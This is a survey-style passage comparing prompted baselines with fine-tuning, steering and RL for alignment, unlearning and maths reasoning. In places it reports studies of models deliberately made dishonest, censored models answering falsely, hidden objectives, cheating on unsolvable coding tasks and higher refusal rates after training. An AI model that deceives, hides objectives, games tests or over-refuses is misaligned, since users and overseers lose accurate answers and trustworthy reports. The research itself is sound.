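### Prompting against activation steering

The demand for a prompted baseline also applies to methods that leave the prompt alone and intervene inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these while the model writes, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed vector:

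new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

A simple way to get the vector is to average the activations on texts about a topic and subtract the average on other texts. Researchers hope such methods will be easier to interpret than fine-tuning and harder to circumvent than a prompt, but until 2025 most tests of them were small.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a large one. The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judges how well the answer includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

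score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a fluent and relevant answer that ignores the concept gets 0, and so does one that keeps mentioning the bridge without addressing the request.

The test used instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. Most competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The steering methods were also tested at 14 strengths, with five requests used to choose the best strength and five others for the final score. For the prompted baseline, a language model simply wrote a prompt for each concept. The table averages the scores over the two layers.

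| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector learned from examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder (a vector found without labels) | 0.16 | 0.17 |

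Across both models the prompt averaged 0.894, the highest of all the methods. LoReFT beat it in one of the four settings, by 0.701 to 0.698. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model, and on just 20 concepts. The fairer comparison is with the prompt's average on that model, which was 0.71. On the larger model the prompt scored about 50% higher, while the other methods improved little or got worse. A prompted baseline may well become harder to beat as models get better at following instructions, though two models from one family are limited evidence.

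The task does suit prompting, because the concepts come with descriptions in words and both Gemma models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Steering might have a better chance with a trait that is hard to describe. The prompt's success also depends on that earlier fine-tuning, so AxBench shows only that these further interventions did no better than prompting a model that already followed instructions well, not that training is unnecessary in general.

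### Steering that learns from prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to improve steering by studying how a successful prompt changes a model's activations. They found large changes at some words and very small ones at others, whereas the usual steering methods apply the same strength everywhere. Their method estimates from each activation how strongly to steer at that point. The most successful version steers at every layer and is trained to minimise the difference between the steered activations and those that a prompt produces.

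On the AxBench concepts for one layer of each model, this version scored 0.871 against the prompt's 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. Its answers included the concept more reliably, though on the smaller model they became noticeably less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted their own training for this benchmark but reused the prompt scores that Wu and colleagues had published 16 months earlier. Their lead of 0.045 on the larger model might disappear if someone put as much effort into improving the prompts.

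Results on other tasks were mixed. In tests of personality traits, including sycophancy, the researchers chose the steering strength that made the text about as coherent as prompted text. Steering then beat prompting narrowly on two Llama models, by 92.5 to 91.5 and 96.4 to 95.7 out of 100, and by 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. The steering method was trained on the models' own prompted answers with the failures removed, which may explain how it outperformed prompting. On instructions about format, such as writing a certain number of sections, the best versions of the method narrowly beat prompting on two models and lost on two others, by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. Combining steering with prompting worked better than prompting alone on all four models, but made the text less coherent on most of them.

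The choice of prompt casts doubt on an apparent draw between the two approaches in a September 2026 study, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise one of four values when answering questions about climate: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Steering towards one value tends to bring in the others too, so they devised a correction. To score the method, a judge compares steered answers with ordinary ones. The score is how often the judge finds more of the intended value in the steered answer, minus the average of the same rate for the other three values.

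Corrected steering scored 14.0 points over 200 questions, and prompting the model to emphasise the value scored 16.9. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but this does not establish that the methods are equally good. The comparison was also slightly confounded because the prompted answers used a higher temperature and a lower length limit.

The instruction in this comparison began "Please emphasize" and named the value. Pan and colleagues tried three instructions on 50 of the questions, and this one scored lowest, at 12.6. Adding a description of the value raised the score to 21.5. Giving the model a role, such as an environmental justice advocate, raised it to 29.2, nearly twice the 15.3 that corrected steering achieved on the same questions. Fifty questions is a small sample, and they ran only the weakest instruction on all 200, but the main comparison would probably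 have favoured prompting if they had used either of the other two.

Pan and colleagues treat this sensitivity to wording as a disadvantage of prompting, and it is one for someone who wants predictable control over how strongly a model expresses a value. Steering has a numerical strength setting and can combine 70% of one value with 30% of another, which is awkward to express in a prompt. When prompting is the baseline, though, this sensitivity is a reason to try more than one prompt. If a second version of the instruction adds nine points, the first was a poor measure of what prompting can do.

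Their most useful result for practice comes from combining the two methods. On 100 questions, the weakest instruction alone scored 17.1 and corrected steering alone scored 12.9, while the instruction plus steering at half strength scored 27.7. The writing was about as good as with steering alone. Steering evidently added something this instruction did not, but nobody has checked whether it would add as much to the better prompts.

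### How far the requirement reaches

Whether a paper needs to pass this test depends on what it claims. "The new weights behave better under the standard prompt" can be true no matter how well the old weights would have done with a better prompt. "Training taught the model to be honest" is a stronger claim, and it is undermined if a prompt gets equally honest answers from the starting model. The stronger claim also fails if the trained model beats only a poor prompt, as the difference between plain and URIAL-style examples shows.

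The baseline prompt should also take little effort to produce. URIAL's three examples meet this condition because somebody wrote them once and used them for every question, and a second or third wording of an instruction surely meets it too. Summaries of the trained model's answers do not. Neither does a search through hundreds of examples scored on the test questions, which also gives the baseline information it should not have. There is a good deal of room for disagreement about prompts between these extremes, and a method that beats a one-sentence instruction might lose to an optimised page-long prompt.

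Training may still be useful even when a prompt scores higher. URIAL adds about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to every conversation, although caching reduces the extra computation. Training may also help a model that already has a good prompt, as steering did in the combined tests. Two models that tie on one benchmark can also differ elsewhere. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same few examples gave Mistral-7B v0.2 similar scores for its first reply but different scores for its second. Models with matching scores can differ even more in unlearning, where someone can prompt a model to act as if it had forgotten information that its weights still contain.

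## The case that prompting cannot stand in for training

A system prompt improves a model's behaviour only while it is in place and the model follows it. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it out. A company that builds a product on the model will probably write its own system prompt, which may not mention honesty. Even if an instruction to be honest stays, it may be three sentences at the top of a conversation of fifty thousand words, many of them from a user who wants the opposite. The model must also process the prompt on every call. Over a million conversations, a prompt as long as URIAL adds about a billion tokens of input.

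Training might change what the model does when nobody instructs it. A prompt can cover only the situations its writer thinks of, whereas training could shift a general tendency that also appears in situations nobody anticipated. If it does, a tie between a prompted model and a trained one is weak evidence that they are equally well aligned. The tie covers only one test and one pair of settings. A developer also needs to know the scores under the other settings in which the model will be used, some of which hostile users will choose. Two models that both score 75 with a cooperative user might score 70 and 30 with a hostile one.

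The logic is hard to fault, but only experiments can show whether the effects of training last longer than those of prompting. A direct test would put a prompted model and a trained model with about the same score under the same pressure and compare how much each one gets worse. It is not enough to show that the trained model holds up better than a model without a helpful prompt, because the proposed alternative to training is to use that prompt.

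### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI started from fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that test each trait in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. Each conversation has criteria for a good answer, which in this case are to avoid updating the whole fleet and to state the remaining risk. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model being trained for meeting these criteria.

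These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was a standard mix. The control model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mix. Unlike a default baseline, the control also received further reinforcement learning, so improvements that any such training would bring do not count as gains from the new data.

The model trained on beneficial traits beat the control on 44 (83%) of 53 evaluations built independently of the new dataset. These evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

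Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested what caused the gains by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved on seven. The gains evidently depended on the reward, not just on exposure to difficult conversations. A version whose special data came only from health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks with no honest solution, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the control's 0.136. Defenders of training have this kind of transfer in mind. A prompt about careful health advice might also change how a model writes code, but the study did not try one.

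Some of the improvement seems to come from caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, and the control refused 13.2%. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement, because where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations drawn from real user traffic, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points, so users might notice a smaller difference than the full set of benchmarks suggests.

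### A prompted control, and behaviour under pressure

The comparison on 53 evaluations has no prompted control. A smaller experiment on persistence includes one, almost incidentally. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran both models on five health and mental health evaluations, with the standard prompt and with added instructions that encouraged either careful or harmful medical advice. The table shows the average scores.

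| | Standard prompt | Helpful instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 0.395 | 0.483 | 0.144 |
| Model trained on beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.548 | 0.336 |

The helpful instruction raised the control's score by 0.088, while training raised it by 0.060. The control with the instruction therefore outscored the trained model without it, and anyone who requires training to beat a prompt would give the training no credit. But training still added 0.065 when the instruction was also used, so the two benefits hardly overlapped, and a developer who will use the instruction anyway would still gain from training. The instruction was specific to medicine, and a general one might achieve less across all 53 evaluations.

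Under the harmful instruction, the control lost 0.251 and the trained model lost 0.119. Under a second harmful instruction, about mental health, the control lost 0.211 and the trained model lost 0.032. The two models responded about equally to the helpful instruction, so the training seems to have made the model harder to push towards harm without making it less responsive to prompts in general.

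This is good evidence that the effects of training last, but it does not show that they last longer than the effects of prompting, because the control received the harmful instruction without a helpful one. In practice, a developer's system prompt would still be there when a user tried to get the model to misbehave. The persistence results do not include a control with both instructions, which would have shown how much protection the prompt gives.

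Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see how far the damage spread. On two health evaluations, the model trained on beneficial traits dropped by an average of 0.26, nearly as much as the comparison model's 0.33. On three broader measures of alignment, it dropped by only 0.10, against 0.36 for the comparison model. This result may be the strongest argument for training, because a system prompt offers little protection against someone who fine-tunes the weights and can also remove the prompt. However, the comparison model was the one from before reinforcement learning, not the compute-matched control, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any reinforcement learning might make a model more resistant.

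### Eleven characters, trained and prompted

A 2026 study, *Side Effects of Character Training*, compares training with prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It uses 11 constitutions, each a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a trait such as goodness, humour, remorse or sycophancy. The prompted models get the constitution as a system prompt. The trained models are trained on answers that a stronger model gave while following the constitution, and are tested without it.

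The scoring method, EigenBench, has models judge each other. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and a third comments on how well each answer fits a constitution and then picks the better one. The judge does not know which models wrote the answers, and those models do not know which constitution the judge is applying. From many such verdicts the method calculates t, each model's share of the group's trust, and it gives more weight to verdicts from models that the others trust. With N models in the group, the score is

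Elo = 1500 + 400 × log10(N × t)

so a lead of 156 points means about 2.5 times as much trust.

Training raised the score on the intended trait by 156 points on average. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness, which Qwen's developers had already trained for, to 241 for sycophancy. Prompting was very effective for humour, nonchalance, poeticism and sarcasm, but did far less for the loving and misalignment constitutions. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the score by 223 points, while prompting with it lowered the score by 26.

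Unequal help may account for part of that difference. The trained models learned from answers that a stronger model had written under a prompt, while the prompted models got a constitution and no examples. Including a few of those answers in the prompt would have made the baseline fairer. The comparison also put the trained models at a disadvantage, because they had not gone through the last stage of the training method. That stage produced the highest score for the loving constitution when the study tested it separately.

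Training and prompting also had different side effects. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the starting model on the misalignment constitution, compared with 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. Prompted sarcasm had no such effect, because the judges took it for obvious play-acting. Training on any constitution except goodness, even the loving one, lowered the model's goodness score. Several of the prompts raised it. Even the misalignment prompt did, because the model answered the dilemmas ethically despite the prompt. Prompting was safer on these two traits, although the study's overall summary is that prompting has somewhat stronger side effects than training.

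In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions, then prompted each model with each of the three. Leaving aside effects specific to one combination of training and prompt, training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. The loving model stayed loving under every prompt, which supports the claim that training outlasts instructions. But a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour. Perhaps a trained character lasts only when it agrees with what the model learned earlier. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the AI-risk dilemmas are a poor test of traits like poeticism.

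### Honesty techniques compared

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of ways to make dishonest models tell the truth, using 32 models that showed different kinds of dishonesty. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that the models were honest 27% of the time on average at the start, 52% after fine-tuning, and 65% when certain prompts were added to the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning used examples, unrelated to the test scenarios, in which the model answers honestly although the prompt encourages deception.

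Fine-tuning was the best single technique in the comparison, which implies that the prompts alone scored below 52%. If so, a developer who already used those prompts would gain more than 13 points by adding fine-tuning, though the exact gain depends on the score for the prompts alone. Prompting also did something that fine-tuning did not, since the combination scored higher than fine-tuning alone.

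Training had a much clearer advantage in another project the digest describes. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting simple factual errors. When later questioned about a hidden objective, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the model without this training revealed none.

Models that researchers deliberately made dishonest may differ from models that became dishonest in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The researchers used the same 10 questions to choose the best version of each technique, then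 tested that version on 90 others.

Three approaches increased truthful answers most reliably, though no technique eliminated false ones. The three were a prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, running the model without its chat template, and fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, fine-tuning brought out by far the most facts. Over ten answers to each question, the fine-tuned model revealed 73% of the facts the researchers sought, compared with 26% for the starting model. The researchers did not fine-tune the three much larger models they tested, but both prompting techniques raised those models' honesty scores substantially from below 30%.

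Trained behaviour may weaken over a long conversation, just as critics of prompting expect a system prompt to. Filling the prompt with answers to random chat questions unrelated to truthfulness made the models noticeably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of the 16 examples comes from having any earlier exchanges in the context, and that models may lose some of their trained-in censorship in longer conversations. The effect did not simply grow with length, since it was strongest at 16 examples and weaker beyond that. Still, anyone who argues that long conversations dilute instructions should check whether they also dilute trained behaviour.

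Fine-tuning also has a mixed record at catching lies. In Anthropic's comparison, asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking the same question of a model fine-tuned for honesty gave 0.88, the best result of any method. (AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing gives 0.5.) In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors specifically for the job. These detectors barely beat prompted ones on kinds of lies that differed from the training examples, and larger prompted models often did better. Detecting lies is a different task from telling the truth, but the result shows that training does not always generalize to new situations better than prompting.

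### What unlearning benchmarks can detect

Unlearning methods are meant to remove something from a model, such as private data or knowledge useful for building weapons, without retraining it from scratch. They are a good test of whether models with equal scores can still differ, because a model that doesn't produce the information may have lost it or may still contain it.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested prompts and filters on three benchmarks that researchers had used to evaluate fine-tuning. The first uses 300 questions about Harry Potter to rate how familiar a model seems with the books. A two-sentence instruction to answer as if it had never known the books halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but just 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction also cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test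 of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while a version fine-tuned for 120 steps scored 56%. Larger models given the same instruction appeared less familiar with the books than the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did, but in that comparison both the method and the model size differ.

On the second benchmark, TOFU, the model has to forget some of the fictional authors it learned about in fine-tuning. A one-line instruction had no effect. A filter that searched the text for those authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about them and none of the other questions. It worked because almost every question names exactly one author. A keyword search is not a serious unlearning method, so its success is better evidence about the benchmark than about unlearning.

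The third benchmark, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Here a lower score means better unlearning, and guessing would give about 25%. The last column shows accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge, which should stay high.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
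| RMU (changes weights) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| SSD (changes weights) | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter suppressed the dangerous answers about as well as SSD and did much less damage to general knowledge. RMU was clearly better than the filter on biology and cybersecurity but had no effect on chemistry. RMU also cut the score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4 to 25.9, whereas the filter lowered it only to 48.2. Thaker and colleagues call the guardrails comparable to fine-tuning, which is fair for the benchmarks taken together but would be misleading for biology, where the best fine-tuning method was 16 points ahead.

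Where the scores match, one reading is that fine-tuning added little. Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through the developer's software and ask ordinary questions. Under those conditions users see only the answers, so a filter that produces the right answers is enough, and it is much cheaper than fine-tuning.

The other reading is that fine-tuning did add something that the benchmarks could not measure. A prompted model still has all the information in its weights, but a benchmark that only tests answers to ordinary questions would give it the same score as a model that had forgotten that information. Thaker and colleagues themselves ask for measurements that can separate the two approaches, and suggest examining the weights directly.

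The second reading is correct about the benchmarks, but that does not show that fine-tuning removes the information. Thaker and colleagues note that other researchers had already extracted Harry Potter facts from the fine-tuned model by 2024. Pan and Wang (2026) write in *ICCU* that methods which change the weights often suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, so later training can bring the behaviour back. They also say that when requests to forget arrive one after another, each new round of fine-tuning can undo earlier ones and reduce the model's general ability.

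Their own method does not change the model's weights. A language model reads groups of examples of the material to be forgotten and writes a plain-language rule for refusing each topic. The system then looks up the relevant rules for each question. With the rules used as a filter on WMDP, the system refused at least 93% of the dangerous questions and at most 3.3% of general knowledge questions. A filter adapted from the 2024 paper refused 33% to 76% of the dangerous questions, depending on the subject and the model, and 15% to 28% of the general ones. So the guardrails that roughly matched fine-tuning in 2024 were far from the best available, and a fine-tuning method that narrowly beat them might lose to a better filter.

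These refusal rates, however, don't measure what information remains in the weights. Good refusals may be enough if a developer keeps the weights private and controls every request. But if the weights are public, showing a benefit from fine-tuning requires trying to recover the information from both models and finding that it is harder to recover from the fine-tuned one.

### The objection to prompting base models

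A different objection applies when the starting model is a base model, because the most likely continuation of a text need not be true. If the prompt looks like a pupil's homework, the model may predict a mistake even if it could work out the right answer. A right answer may also be only the most likely text, so it does not show that the model would reason its way to the truth in general. The problem is especially serious in tests of reasoning, where researchers want to know how the model reached its answer as well as whether the answer is correct.

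Casademunt and colleagues' results include an example, although their models had already had chat training. They removed the chat template and had the models continue a document about how a censored AI and an unbiased AI would answer. The models often wrote falsehoods but attributed them to the censored AI. A crude scorer would count these as the models' own errors, although they were accurate predictions of what such a document would contain.

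A prompted base model may score low only because the prompt suggested the wrong kind of document. The choice of prompt can make a large difference. In mathematics, worked examples nearly closed the gap between base and instruction-trained models. The best score so far from a base model is therefore a lower bound on what its weights can do, and the apparent gain from training may shrink when someone finds a better prompt.

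Prompted base models are still useful baselines despite this objection. If a simple prompt lets the starting model match the trained one, that counts against the training, but if it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret. A useful extra control is to train the starting model a little on unrelated material, just enough that it answers questions in the expected way. For the censored models, fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples alone increased truthfulness, though less than fine-tuning on honesty examples did. With the chat-tuned model as the control, the honesty examples would get credit only for the additional gain. The objection matters much less when the starting model is already instruction-trained.

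### Where the three views part

People who prefer a default baseline, those who want a prompted one and those who think prompting cannot replace training could all accept every number in this section. They disagree first about how much of a typical gain better settings, such as a good instruction, would explain. A default baseline is badly misleading if a good instruction usually accounts for most of the gain, but does little harm if it usually accounts for a tenth. In OpenAI's health experiment, the instruction achieved more than the training, while in Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques, fine-tuning did better than prompts. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all behaviours.

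The second disagreement is about whether a prompted model that behaves like a trained one will still do so when conditions change. Someone who thinks training changes a model more deeply than prompting should expect the prompted model's behaviour to deteriorate faster, even if both start with the same score. The loving character that no prompt could dislodge fits this expectation, but the censorship that weakened as the context filled up does not. Applying the same pressure to both models from equal starting scores could change minds on either side.

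The third is how to equate effort. It is unclear whether a constitution pasted into a system prompt is a fair match for training on thousands of answers from a stronger model, or how a single medical instruction compares with 5% of a reinforcement learning run. Matching the computing used in training would allow an enormous search for prompts, while matching staff time might allow only an afternoon of trying them. Someone who pays for every token would count the cost of running the prompt for the life of the product, but someone who wants to know what the weights contain would ignore it. Until the two sides agree on what to hold equal, they can disagree about whether the same baseline is weak or generous.

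## Reinforcement learning gains measured against repaired baselines

Some of the most closely audited cases of a weak baseline come from papers on mathematics. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, the models and test questions are public, and several research groups have scored the same starting models, so if two groups get different scores, someone can usually find out why. These audits found that a poor prompt makes a starting model look worse than it is. The same error can affect tests that count honest answers, and it would be harder to spot in an alignment paper.

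### Seven papers and their starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers that reported improving a language model's reasoning with some form of reinforcement learning. Several of the papers used surprisingly little information, such as a single training example, the model's own confidence or even random rewards. Without rerunning the experiments, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the score each paper gave for its starting model with the score published by the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the published one. In quite a few, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model's published score.

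The audit lists four ways a test of the starting model can go wrong. All four can also hurt the trained model's results, but usually less.

Answer format is the best documented of these, and it accounted for most of the 30.6-point gain in Lyu's experiment. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only when the scoring program finds a correct answer, so the model soon learns to put its answers in the typeset box that the program checks. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a model rewarded for format alone. For the first 15 training steps, it improved about as much as a model rewarded for correct answers, and format accounted for about 85% of the improvement in that phase. After that, it hardly improved. One of the audited papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), includes a similar check. Rewarding format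 alone raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 29 points, and rewarding correct answers to a single problem added 7.4 more.

A badly chosen temperature should also hurt the starting model more than the trained one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning consistently lowers a model's entropy, so the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next words. Changing the temperature then affects its output less. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with fine-tuned models in their tests of URIAL.

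Output limits matter because a solution that runs out of space before its last line counts as wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, another of the audited papers, observed that Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to repeating themselves, and that a reward for avoiding repetition was enough to raise their scores. A starting model that repeats itself until it hits the limit loses points that training can restore without teaching it any mathematics. (The bias can also go the other way, if training makes the answers longer.)

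The fourth fault is leaving out worked examples, which show an untrained model what kind of answer the test expects. The trained model has already learned this from its rewards. Qwen's developers include examples when they test their base models, which is partly why their published scores are higher. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare those scores with those of a trained model tested without examples. They defend the comparison by arguing that the papers claim better reasoning, and that adding examples takes no effort.

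### What remains of the gain from random rewards

Shao and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question and then makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded one version for correct answers, a second by coin toss, and a third for matching answers they knew to be wrong. After 300 steps, the coin-toss version had gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for the version rewarded for correct answers.

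Both gains start from a score of 49.4. The same model scores 64.3 on the standardised evaluation that the audit used. Prabhu helped write both that evaluation and the audit, but two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report similar scores for the model, 64.8 and 63.6. The table subtracts 64.3 from each final score, except in the last column, which subtracts 68.8, the highest score Shao and colleagues themselves got from the starting model by changing its prompt.

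| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 68.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| One example with its correct answer | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

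Measured against the better baseline of 64.3, the gain from true rewards falls by half and the gain from random rewards falls by 70%. The model trained for format scores slightly below the starting model. True rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points with either baseline, because the starting score cancels out. But random rewards produce 74% of the gain from true rewards with the paper's baseline, and 46% with the better one. The paper's most surprising claim, that random rewards nearly match true ones, therefore depends on the low starting score.

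The last column probably understates the benefit of training. The prompt that scored 68.8 was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Shao and colleagues say that other irrelevant prompts do not always help, so this one stands out partly because it did well on the test questions.

### Would a better test raise both scores?

A reader of the audit pointed out that this kind of subtraction mixes two tests, because the trained model's score comes from the original paper and the starting model's comes from somewhere else. If the better test added 15 points to every model's score, the starting model would rise to 64, but the trained model would rise by the same amount and the gain would not change. Checking this required running both models through the same good test.

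The auditors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They again asked whether reinforcement learning is improving reasoning ability if different settings can raise accuracy without any training. The reader had at first taken the audit to mean that the papers were probably wrong, but after this exchange suggested concluding only that they had not provided enough evidence to be confident in their claims.

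That conclusion is fair to what the audit showed on its own. Other evidence, however, makes an equal rise for both models unlikely. Shao and colleagues repeated their training with several prompts, using each prompt for both training and testing. Under three of them the starting model scored 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2, yet after training the scores were similar. A better prompt raised the start and left the finish about where it was, so the gain shrank. (They trained a new model for each prompt, which is not quite the same as testing one trained model with different prompts.)

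The standardised evaluation supports the same conclusion. In it, three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5 and 79.4 on MATH-500, close to the 78.5 that Shao and colleagues reported for true rewards. If the better test added 15 points to every score, their model would reach about 93, ten points above Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. A gain of 12 to 15 points from true rewards is therefore much more believable than one of 29.

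### Why a sentence about Python was worth 15 points

Repairing the format explains only some of the starting model's improvement. With the default prompt, the scoring program could read 78.9% of the model's answers. If it had read them all, and the unreadable ones had been right as often as the others, the score would have been about 63. But the Latin prompt raised the score to 68.8 with only 84.1% of answers readable. The prompt with the most readable answers, 93.1%, scored 61.6. Some of these prompts must have changed how the model solved the problems.

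Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its solution and predicts the output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of those cases, compared with 28% when it used only words. Making it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training. Training with random rewards also made it use code more often, in up to 95.6% of its answers.

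The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2, and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2. A prompt that repairs one baseline can therefore severely lower another's score, and a researcher who copies a good prompt from a paper about a different model may get a weaker baseline than the default prompt would give.

Random rewards can change a model's habits even though they favour no particular answer. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can shift a probability. They argue that clipping, on average, favours what the model already tends to do, and the gain was no longer reliable when they removed clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. *Exploration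 vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a somewhat different account, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. On either account, a habit that already helps on the test can become more common without the model learning anything from the rewards.

The *Spurious Rewards* team has addressed the problem of prompts, though it seems not to have responded to the audit directly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the full paper, presents the Latin prompt and maintains that the results hold across several prompts. The direction of the effect does hold, but its size depends on the prompt. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, and its summary now adds that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends training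 with spurious rewards as a routine control. The team and its auditors now largely agree about what the random-reward result means, even though the headline gains are still measured from a baseline of 49.4.

### One test for every model

The standardised evaluation comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues. They first measured how much a score can vary when the model stays the same. One of their tests was the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed, which determines which words the software draws, moved scores on it by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8. Many papers were reporting gains of about this size.

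They then tested published models using one procedure. Each model ran with its own best temperature and top-p settings, a suitable chat template and a program that recognises answers written in different ways. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table shows some of the results, with each trained model listed below the starting model it was trained from. The training method was reinforcement learning except where marked.

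| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (start) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** (start) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
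| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** (start) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
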